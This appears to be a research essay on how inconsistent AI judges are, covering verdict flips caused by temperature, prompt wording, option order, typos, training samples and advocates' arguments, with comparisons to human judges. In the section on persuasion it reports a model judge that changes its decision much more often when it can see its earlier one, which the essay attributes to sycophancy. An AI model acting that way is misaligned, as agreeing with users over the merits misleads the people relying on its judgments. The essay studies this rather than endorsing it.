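Setting the temperature to zero usually removes most of the variation between identical runs, but it can make the choice of wording matter more.

Suppose a model slightly prefers yes under one wording and slightly prefers no under another. At temperature $T$, let the chance of a yes be

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a/T}}$$

for the first wording, with $-a$ in place of $a$ for the other. If $a = 0.2$ and $T = 1$, the chances are 55% and 45%, so both wordings give a nearly random answer. As $T$ falls to zero, they become 100% and 0%. Each wording now always gets the same verdict, and the two verdicts are always opposite.

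Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found this pattern in models that choose the better of two answers. They tested 40 pairs of answers under 48 wordings of the instruction, with each answer shown first half of the time. They then split the chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree into parts with different causes. These are the main parts for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, in percentage points:

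| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 35.4 | 0.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Which answer came first | 5.5 | 17.8 |

Lowering the temperature still reduced flips overall, raising agreement between runs with different wordings from 57% to 71%. But the remaining disagreement was systematic, and repeating one prompt would have missed nearly all of it.

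The order of the two answers mattered more than the wording. Feng and colleagues collected groups of four votes, two in each order, and at temperature zero the share of groups that split two against two rose from 19% to 39%. In 905 of 929 such ties across their experiments, Qwen3.6-27B picked the answer shown first in all four votes, so asking in only one order would have produced a unanimous verdict.

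Most models do better than this on ordinary multiple-choice questions. In *SO-Arena* (2026), 14 of 18 models scored above 0.8 out of 1 for keeping their answer when the options were reordered. The two most reliable models overall ranked sixth and eighth for performance, so a buyer can't infer stability from a leaderboard. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 15 models that answered 2,365 easy science questions under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of examples. Some accurate models were unstable, and two models of the same size could differ in stability.

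### One dilemma told in twelve ways

The most detailed evidence on how wording affects verdicts comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. A model can blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or say that it needs more information.

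Another model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two changed how the story was told. One put it in the third person, and the other kept the first person but replaced the forum's vocabulary with plain language, so "AITA" became "Am I at fault?" The other six added a line meant to shift the blame. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all 100 preserved the original conflict.

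Four models then judged all the versions, at a temperature of 0.4, which gave 129,156 judgments. A flip was any departure from the model's majority verdict in three runs on the original post. These are the flip rates, next to the share of posts on which the three original runs did not all agree:

| Model | Three identical runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Changed telling | Added persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
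| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits hardly matter, because their flip rate is within the range of the models' disagreement with themselves. This comparison is too generous to the models. Three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to depart from their majority. With two possible verdicts, the single run departs only a third to two-thirds as often, so the fair comparison is with roughly 3% to 6% rather than 8.3%. For GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, surface edits caused more flips even without this correction. Small edits therefore probably reverse a few verdicts that repetition alone would not, though in some posts the removed sentence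 may have been relevant.

Changing the telling had a much larger effect. For 37.9% of all the dilemmas, the verdict withstood every surface edit but flipped when the telling changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to the change of perspective, but that can only be part of the explanation. The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and the version that stayed in the first person still flipped 21.3%. Most of the effect seems to come from dropping the forum's vocabulary, or from something else both rewrites had in common. Perhaps the forum's name leads a model to judge as the forum's users would, and most of their verdicts favour the narrator.

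The added lines are harder to interpret because some of them contain evidence. If a narrator admits to reacting this way before, a judge may be right to change the verdict. But some of the changes are hard to defend. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious, and he ended by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed no one, but all three blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his question.

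Across all the rewrites in the study, 58% of the flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest changed only who shared the blame or the innocence.

A model's inconsistency on the original post helped predict these flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model 15 times about each of 200 posts and measured the spread of its verdicts. When a model was nearly unanimous, the predicted chance of a flip under rewriting was 15% to 25%. When it was divided about 65 to 35, the chance was 35% to 55%. The correlations are 0.37 to 0.71 in the paper's summary but 0.23 to 0.49 in its results section. In both, the correlation is positive for all four models but far from perfect, so repeating the question a few times can identify some fragile verdicts but can't show that the others are stable.

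### Asking in a different way

The same study also varied the prompt while keeping the dilemmas the same. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the standard instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that a service's operator normally writes, changed 22.5%. This move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Across 1,200 texts, most of them rewritten, agreement between these structured prompts was 67.6%.

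van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the way of asking the largest cause of flips. Their numbers don't quite establish this, because they chose the 1,200 texts so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often. Among the original posts, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those are by far the most stable. The balanced set therefore contains more fragile cases, and we can't compare its flip rates directly with the 7.5% and 24.3% above.

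Giving the models the post with no instructions had the clearest effect. The share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% gave no verdict. The 55% flip rate for this format partly reflects interpretation, because another model had to infer the verdict from free-form advice, and two people who did the same task agreed only 66.1% of the time. But the fourfold drop in blame is too large for interpretation to explain. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice may get a much kinder answer than someone whose case goes through a form with fixed options.

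### Typing errors

Real applications also contain mistakes. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, gave models 3,822 short responses to loaded questions about two named people, such as which of two tired employees "lacked the stamina". The model had to say whether the response pointed to one person, the other or neither. They then added typing errors, informal spellings and missing punctuation, at a level that altered about 47% of the words and word pieces, and counted how often the verdict changed:

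| Model | Year of release | Missing punctuation and capitals only | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 2026 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 4.3% | 12.3% |

GPT-5.4's flip rate stayed close to 2% for every kind of error, so some of its flips may have come from repetition, which Ryu and colleagues didn't measure separately.

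In the weaker models, the flips went mostly one way. With typing errors alone, Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people and only 2 in the other direction. For GPT-5.4, the numbers were 30 and 24. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a model needs the whole passage to determine that it supports neither person, but can pick one from a surviving fragment. One-sided errors don't average out over many cases, so if a benefits office used such a model, people who type badly could be worse off as a group.

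### Newer models and longer reasoning

Ryu and colleagues' results suggest that newer models handle messy text better, although the newest models they tested may also be the most capable for other reasons. There is less evidence on whether newer models also do better when a case is told differently or the question is asked differently, because the four main models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

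Longer reasoning has mixed effects on stability. o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 28% of the 50 legal questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave it, compared with 43% for GPT-4o on the full set. o1 ran at a temperature of 1, which should have made it less stable. But when Feng and colleagues let Gemma4-31B reason before choosing between two answers, the chance that two identical runs disagreed rose from 1.3% to 9.3%. Its estimated error fell, so the model appeared to become more accurate but less repeatable.

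Both results make sense if reasoning gives a model more chances to diverge and more chances to find the right answer. Different lines of reasoning can reach the same answer when a problem has one correct solution, but they may not when the case is contestable.

On the balanced set of moral dilemmas, four reasoning models had an overall flip rate of 19.4%, not much below the rates for ordinary models. van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for passages where a model rechecked its conclusion. When a model rechecked under all three ways of asking, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck on the same dilemmas, so the difficulty of a dilemma probably leads to both rechecking and flips, rather than rechecking causing the flips.

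Some flips correct mistakes. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Qwen-3.5-4B labelled the same contract terms under several conditions. One change in how the researchers requested the output altered 15 of 90 labels. Nine of the new labels corrected an error and three introduced one.

The figures below come from different tasks and count flips in different ways, so they can't be used to rank the causes. Researchers have tested the remedies for rounding, but most of the other remedies are precautions that still need testing.

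| Cause | Measured size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in different batches | Up to about 1% of word choices in a small model (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | Higher precision or a fixed order of additions |
| Rounding on different processors | 31–100% of written answers differ somewhere, though not necessarily in the verdict (Cooper and colleagues) | Higher precision and a fixed order of additions |
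| Repetition at temperature zero | Both answers within 20 runs on 10.6–50.4% of hard legal questions (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme) | Several runs, with the split on record |
| Order of two options | 17.8 points of the chance of disagreement in one model at temperature zero (Feng and colleagues) | Both orders, with a referral if the answers differ |
| Wording of the instruction | 5.4 points in the same model (Feng and colleagues) | Several wordings with the same meaning |
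| Surface edits to the case | 7.5% of verdicts (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | Several versions of the case, with a referral if the verdicts differ |
| Vocabulary and perspective | 21.3% in the first person, 27.3% in the third (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | A standard form that collects the relevant facts |
| Order or place of the instructions | 22.5–22.8% of verdicts in a balanced sample (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | One fixed procedure, after tests against alternatives |
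| Typing errors and informal spelling | 1.8–12.3% of verdicts (Ryu and colleagues) | A more robust model, or spelling correction before the decision |

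## Whether flips fall on hard cases or clear ones

A flip rate alone can't show whether a model is defective, because it doesn't distinguish flips on hard cases from flips on clear ones. Suppose a housing office has 1,000 claims, 100 contestable and 900 clear, and a small change in wording reverses the model's verdict on 50. If all 50 are contestable, the model's boundary runs through cases on which informed people disagree. Any sharp rule needs a boundary, and that is the best place for it. Wording still shouldn't have decided those claims, but either verdict was defensible. If 45 of the 50 are clear, the model got each of those 45 wrong under one of the two wordings, and a better model would have avoided those errors.

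Clear cases are usually more common than hard ones, so we need each kind's flip rate as well as its share of all flips. If a set has 100 contestable claims and 900 clear ones, and 10% of the contestable claims and 2% of the clear ones flip, most flips still fall on clear claims, 18 compared with 10.

Whether flips fall on hard cases or clear ones also depends on how researchers measure difficulty. They have used the model's own margin, disagreement between models and disagreement between human labels, and these measures don't identify the same cases as hard.

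### The model's own close calls

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's margin predicts its flips. They took French questions from seven kinds of task, including reading comprehension and mathematics, and damaged the spelling by dropping apostrophes, removing accents or replacing letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. Each question had a lightly edited version and a heavier one that added more edits to the first. The heavier version changed only about 5% or 10% of the words. Six open models from 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered the original and both edited versions of 3,360 questions.

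Every question had a fixed list of answers, so the margin was the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. For each model, Yu and colleagues took the questions it originally got right, split them into four equal groups by margin, and counted how many answers in each group turned wrong. If margins made no difference, each group would contain about 25% of these flips. The group with the smallest margins contained 73% to 97% of them under light edits and 63% to 94% under heavier ones. In five of the six models the share was lower under heavier edits, which makes sense if larger changes can push cases that start further from the boundary across it.

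For Qwen3-32B, the heavier edits turned 79 right answers wrong, and 74 of these were in the smallest-margin group. About 11% of the answers in that group flipped, compared with about 0.25% of the other right answers. For Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, the rates were 22% and 4%. The edits also turned some wrong answers right (56 for Qwen3-32B), but the margin analysis left these out.

A small margin predicts a flip well, but the flip can still be a clear mistake. One question required dividing 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3-14B correctly chose 300 when some accents were missing, then switched to a wrong answer when one more word lost its accent. Nobody could reasonably disagree about the answer. The model was close to its boundary because the question was difficult for it, and a better model would have had a larger margin.

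### Where models disagree with each other

Another way to find hard cases is to ask several models and see where they differ. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gave four models conditions taken from rules and asked whether a fixed check could settle each one. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but someone has to judge whether a disclosure is "adequate". The conditions came from the EU's AI Act, US financial guidance, the rules for an AI agent that handles credit, and a set written for testing.

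Rhodes called a condition borderline if the four models disagreed on its label, and used conditions with unanimous labels as clear controls. Rhodes then reworded the conditions and counted how often each model contradicted its own label. One test placed the condition inside fixed, neutral phrases, so no model could accidentally change its meaning. The other used paraphrases that a separate model had written and checked.

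| Model | Fixed phrases, borderline | Fixed phrases, clear | Paraphrases, borderline | Paraphrases, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |

With fixed phrases, Claude Opus and GPT-4o flipped more than six times as often on borderline conditions as on clear ones. The other two models showed no such pattern in that test. One of them, Llama, flipped more often on clear conditions, but there were only 60 of those, so the difference could be chance.

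This looks like what a sharp rule would do, with most flips near a disputed line. Rhodes instead calls it "a bug, not humility", arguing that if the borderline conditions were truly ambiguous, the models would be uncertain about the same ones, but they gave firm and opposite answers. That evidence is weak, because the instructions forbade hedging, so even an uncertain model had to give a firm answer. Opposite answers could also come from models that draw the line at different points on the same scale. That would explain why, of 231 conditions from regulations, GPT-4o called 41 checkable and Llama called 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's.

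The credit agent's rules give the argument more support. On those rules, GPT-4o called more conditions checkable than Llama did, so neither model was consistently stricter than the other. Rhodes also accepts that some conditions are grey and have no correct label. The flips of Claude Opus and GPT-4o therefore clustered where models disagree, but we don't know how many of those conditions informed people would dispute.

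Disagreement between models is also an unstable way to define a hard case. With three models, 54% of the conditions from the AI Act were borderline, and adding a fourth raised this to 65%. When Rhodes gave all four models longer instructions with worked examples, the share fell to 34%. But across both sets of regulations, on the conditions where the models newly agreed, their labels matched the reference labels only 58% of the time, compared with 89% where they had agreed without the longer instructions.

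### Clear cases flip too

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used human labels to sort cases. They studied models that judge whether an AI agent acted safely by comparing a record of its actions with a written safety policy. The content of the records stayed the same, and only the wording of the policy changed.

Weng and colleagues used three kinds of rewrite meant to preserve the policy's meaning, which changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions to the front. They kept one of these rewrites only if all three people who checked it agreed that it had the same prohibitions, exceptions and level of strictness, among other things. Two more kinds deliberately shifted the meaning a little, for example by weakening "must not" to "should avoid".

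Most of the records already had two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called a case clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed. They called a flip explainable if the case was ambiguous or the rewrite had shifted the meaning, and unreasonable if a rewrite that preserved the meaning had reversed the verdict on a clear case. Across four small commercial models, 53–72% of flips were explainable and 18–43% were unreasonable. They classed the few others as borderline.

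They treat 18–43% as an upper bound because rewrites that move an exception to the front may draw attention to it, even though the order of clauses shouldn't matter. Unreasonable flips made up 15.1–34.4% of what remained after excluding those rewrites.

These shares partly reflect how the test was built. Three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning, and two-thirds of the labelled cases that DeepSeek-V3.2 judged were clear. If its flips had been spread evenly across rewrites and cases, about 40% would have counted as unreasonable. In fact 43% did, so ambiguity seems to have made little difference to where this model flipped. GPT-5.4-mini judged equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, so an even spread would have made 30% of its flips unreasonable, compared with the actual 18%.

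Flip rates make the comparison more direct. These are the rates for meaning-preserving rewrites, after subtracting the rate at which the model contradicted itself on identical prompts:

| Model | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, counting unreadable replies as flips | 21.5% | 25.9% |

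The rates for clear and ambiguous cases are almost the same, but most models had only 50 ambiguous cases, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Because only about 10% of the cases in the full collection are ambiguous, at these rates nearly nine in ten of the flips that rewording causes in the first three models would fall on clear cases.

A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), did better, in that rewording the policy caused no more flips than repeating the same prompt. Even so, 31% of its flips under meaning-preserving rewrites were on clear cases. These flips probably came from variation between runs rather than from the wording, but it is still a defect when a clear case gets a different verdict on a second run.

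This can be reconciled with the French results, where flips were heavily concentrated among close calls, if a case can be close for a model but clear to people, like the division of 30,000 by 100. The flips also fell mostly on different cases in different models. For any two of the four small models, fewer than a fifth of the cases that flipped in at least one flipped in both. As with the legal questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeated, case difficulty probably explains only a small part of the instability.

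Some of these flips corrected mistakes. In one case, an agent rightly refused a plainly illegal request, yet a model judged the agent's behaviour unsafe in all three runs with the original policy. Moving an irrelevant exception to the front changed the verdict to safe.

### When the training sample decides

Older prediction models can be arbitrary in another way. A trained model may always give the same person the same score, but a slightly different training sample might have produced a model that gives the opposite verdict.

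Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this with COMPAS, a widely used set of US records for predicting whether people will reoffend. They set some people aside for testing and drew 101 random samples from the records of the rest. They trained one model on each sample and had all 101 models judge every person in the test group. If $B_0$ models predict that someone won't reoffend and $B_1$ predict that they will, with $B = B_0 + B_1$, the person's self-consistency is

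$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)},$$

the chance that two randomly chosen models agree. It is 1 if all 101 agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, so at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so their prediction was almost a coin toss that depended on the training sample. These figures are for random forests, which combine many decision trees. An office that trained only one model would see a definite answer for each person and no sign that other models would disagree.

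Arbitrariness varies a lot between datasets. On Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, though the predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women. *Observational Multiplicity*, by George, Needell and Ustun (2025), studies how individual predictions could change if the training labels had been different, and also finds that some groups are often affected more than others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that many equally accurate models can still agree about most people, so they may conflict far less than in the worst case.

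These flips fall mainly on hard cases. Cooper and colleagues had a group of models abstain on anyone in Old Adult whose self-consistency was below 0.75. The error rate was 8% on the remaining people and would have been close to 40% on those excluded, compared with 17% for a single model classifying everyone. "Hard" here means hard to predict. Informed people wouldn't dispute whether someone reoffended or what they earned once they knew, but the data don't settle it in advance, and a yes-or-no prediction doesn't show that uncertainty.

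Better models can remove some of this arbitrariness. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 1,500 medical models and found fewer conflicting predictions when larger models were also more accurate. Averaging models also helps, but it can make verdicts more stable without making them more accurate. When Cooper and colleagues averaged models in groups before comparing them, the groups agreed more often and left fewer people without a verdict, but the error rate among people who received one rose from 8% to 14%.

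Little is known about how often a flipped verdict changes what happens to people, because officials may not follow the model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a way to find out in college admissions by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models provides the score a reviewer sees.

### Confident mistakes and doubtful labels

A model's margin is its own estimate, so it can't reveal the model's confident mistakes. On unedited questions, Yu and colleagues counted the wrong answers to which the model had given a probability of at least 80%. These made up 2.8% of all answers from Qwen3-32B and 16.6% from Gemma-3-27B. The two models were about equally accurate, at 81% and 79%, but nearly four in five of Gemma's mistakes were confident. The same margin can therefore mean very different things in two models.

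Rescaling can make a model's probabilities match its accuracy better on average. Yu and colleagues fitted one number per model on unedited questions and used it to stretch or shrink the gaps between scores, which improved the match even on misspelled text. But rescaling doesn't change which answer is most likely, so it can't correct a wrong verdict.

Repeating the question may not reveal the same mistakes. Rhodes had a model extract facts five times from records of an agent's work, including whether the agent had given advice on restructuring. Deciding what counts as advice takes judgment, yet the answer was identical every time. Across the test's 20 conditions, consistency didn't distinguish those that needed judgment from those that didn't. The sample was small, and the required output format may have left little room for variation.

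Human labels are also an imperfect guide to which cases are contestable. Weng and colleagues describe a supposedly clear case in which an agent republished material from a health website. Both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same verdict under the original policy, but switched to "unsafe" under two of the rewrites, because the site required permission for commercial use and attribution for other use. A synonym shouldn't have changed the verdict. But informed people might well disagree about this case, and two matching labels are too few to rule that out.

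Two labels can also differ when people agree about a case. If everyone thinks an agent committed a minor violation, a strict standard makes the case unsafe and a lenient one makes it safe. The models' verdicts raise further doubts about the sorting. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the four small models changed 30–68% of their verdicts on "clear" cases, those whose human labels were the same under both standards. The models may have overreacted, many of these cases may have been less clear than their labels suggested, or the policies may have differed from the standards the human labellers used.

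A better test would have several informed people judge each case under the same policy and would record the model's margin. Yu and colleagues had margins but didn't measure human disagreement, and Weng and colleagues had human labels without margins. We therefore don't know how many of the flips on clear cases a small margin would have predicted.

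## How human judges compare

A model that sometimes changes its verdict on the same case could still be an improvement if human judges change theirs more often. Human consistency is harder to measure, because a judge who receives the same case twenty times will remember it. Most research on human consistency therefore compares the decisions of different judges.

### Which judge hears the case

In the best-known example, *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) concluded that the outcome of a US asylum claim depends largely on which official decides it. They compared judges within the same immigration court, then repeated the comparison for applicants of the same nationality. Clerks often assign cases at random, so over many cases these judges should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims.

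Female judges granted asylum in 54% of their cases and male judges in 37%, according to *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019), a chart of the study's results. Judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation granted asylum more often than others, but even among them women granted a higher share of claims (64.0%) than men (43.2%).

Comparing grant rates can greatly understate how often judges disagree. If a judge who grants 54% of claims and one who grants 37% heard the same claims, they would disagree on at least 17% of them. If their decisions were unrelated, they would disagree on 51%. Two judges who each grant half of all claims could disagree on every one.

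In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise, their word for unwanted variation in judgments. Some judges are harsher than others on average, judges differ in which cases they treat harshly, and the same judge may decide the same case differently on another day. Grant rates capture only the first kind. To capture more, researchers give several professionals identical written cases. The book describes federal judges who chose very different sentences for the same hypothetical defendants, and insurance underwriters who set very different premiums for the same customers. This design rules out differences between cases as an explanation, but the judges never saw a defendant or imposed a real sentence.

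With real cases, some of the variation between judges is legitimate. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, from Syracuse University's TRAC research centre, notes that claims differ in merit and that equal justice doesn't mean equal outcomes. Chance also matters when judges have decided few cases. If two judges each have a 45% chance of granting any claim, their grant rates after 50 claims each will differ by 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time. After 1,000 claims each, chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

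Scholars also disagree about the remedy. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected quotas for grants and recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals. The legal scholar Stephen Legomsky published a response titled *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*. Ten years later the disparities persisted, according to CGRS's *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* (2017).

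### Images altered to fool networks

The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues left open whether small changes to an image can fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. Each photograph appeared for about 63 milliseconds, and the viewer had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers altered some photographs to fool ten image networks, changing pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. For comparison, they also showed photographs with the same alterations flipped upside down, which had almost no effect on networks.

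People made more mistakes when the alterations were the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that errors rose by about 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test by Elsayed and colleagues, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, when a picture of an aeroplane was altered so that networks classified it as a dog, people chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance would explain. But when people had unlimited time, the alterations generally didn't change what they saw.

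Veerabadran and colleagues looked for a weaker effect. They showed people two versions of the same picture, for example an omelette, one altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. There was no time limit. When pixel values changed by at most 2 out of 255, about 390 participants picked the version altered toward the named class 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to design the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time. People's choices among the same pictures shifted when the question named the other class, so they weren't just picking the more distorted image.

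A 2-point shift in such a comparison does not mean that participants' decisions flipped. They could still tell what the original picture showed, and they made few errors when labelling single pictures, even with changes of up to 16.

Other evidence of agreement between people and networks is disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could predict the labels that networks gave to collages, patterns like television static and other odd images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, and found that agreement was close to chance when experiments controlled for these features.

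Human vision is clearly more stable than these networks were against changes designed for networks. But researchers can calculate which change would most affect a network and can't do the same for a human brain, so they have to use substitutes. Elsayed and colleagues had their networks blur each image roughly as the eye does. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study that trained a network to imitate neurons that respond to faces in macaques, then used it to alter images. The alterations swayed people as predicted but weren't subtle. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with unlimited time might still be vulnerable to changes that image networks don't reveal. The experiments also provide no evidence about how a person reads a benefit claim, where the relevant facts are in words and the person usually has more than 63 milliseconds to consider them.

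### When an argument should change the verdict

Courts let both sides argue because an argument may reveal something the judge had missed, so a hearing would be pointless if nothing could persuade the judge. But a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate isn't deciding the case on its merits. Suttle and Lillis tested how language models handle this tension.

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty configurations of these and other models then acted as judges, each time reading one argument for each side, written by different advocates. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out over many trials. If one advocate still wins more than half the time, its arguments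 must be the reason.

All 20 judges favoured the stronger advocates. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won 63% to over 90% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis then changed the set-up in two ways. They swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, and they had each judge decide a case without any arguments before giving it an argument for the opposite result. In one version of this second test the judge saw only the facts and the argument, and in the other it also saw its own earlier decision. These are the results for five of the judges:

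| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdict reversed by swapping the order | Decision changed by a one-sided argument | The same, with its earlier decision in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 61% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
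| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

Swapping the order reversed GPT-5-nano's verdict about as often as a coin toss would, so it probably couldn't distinguish the better argument, even though the first column makes it look hard to persuade. Gemini's similar win rate is more reassuring because its verdict usually stayed the same when the order changed and when it was given only the other side.

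Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision five times as often when it could see its earlier decision in the conversation. The same advocate supplied the arguments in both versions, so their quality can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A change made for that reason is a flip, and the risk of one is smaller when both parties argue, because the model has no single user to agree with.

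Suttle and Lillis tested whether substance mattered by having two advocates each argue against a copy of itself. Only one copy received a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often with all four judges, but its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. Substance therefore had some effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' success came from style.

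Human experts offered no clear standard. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in 100 of them, barely more than the 90 expected from guessing. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst. The model judges were apparently responding to something that these two readers didn't value.

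A judge should change a verdict when an argument supplies a relevant fact, precedent or reason the judge had overlooked. If the argument only makes the same points in better prose, the change is a flip. But even a change for a good reason can be unfair to someone who didn't know which reason to give. If a housing rule exempts carers from an income limit, a claimant who mentions the exemption should win, and so should an equally eligible claimant who doesn't know about it. Scottish Legal News' *Study* (2026) reports the researchers' concern that AI judges could favour people with better lawyers or better AI tools.

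Human judges may also be swayed by how a case is argued. *Refugee Roulette* found that asylum applicants with lawyers were much more likely to win, though this may be partly because lawyers choose stronger claims. Suttle and Lillis didn't give their arguments to human judges, so we don't know whether people would have been less persuadable than the models. Most of the models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

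### What people and models call reasonable

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked people and models the same legal questions. Many laws require conduct to be "reasonable" without giving a number. The study asked about half of its 500 participants for the reasonable amount in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home, and asked the rest for the ideal amount. It also put the questions to 26 models from 2024 and 2025, 20 times each, and told them to answer with a number and no reasoning.

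They conclude that the models broadly track human judgments. On 20 of the 25 questions, however, the spread of answers differed significantly, usually because the models were more uniform. Nearly all of them gave landlords 24 hours, so they treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour governments and companies:

| Question | People's median answer | Models' median answer |
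|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

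Patel and colleagues say that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from the human one, but one model answer, 90 days of detention, was nine times the human answer of 10. The models may have been recalling actual law in some of these cases, since US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and some states treat 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. Whether recalling the law is a fault depends on whether the question asks what the law says or what ordinary people think.

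The apparent bias also has exceptions. The models' answers set lower limits than people's did on the fee a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate and on the number of data breaches acceptable at technology companies. Patel and colleagues didn't design their questions to detect such a bias, and they call for further research. They also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

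Models can agree closely on where a line lies and still be unstable on cases near it. The uniform answers are therefore compatible with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results, in which models often contradicted themselves when asked the same legal question repeatedly. Those questions came from cases on which real judges had disagreed.

### One boundary for everyone

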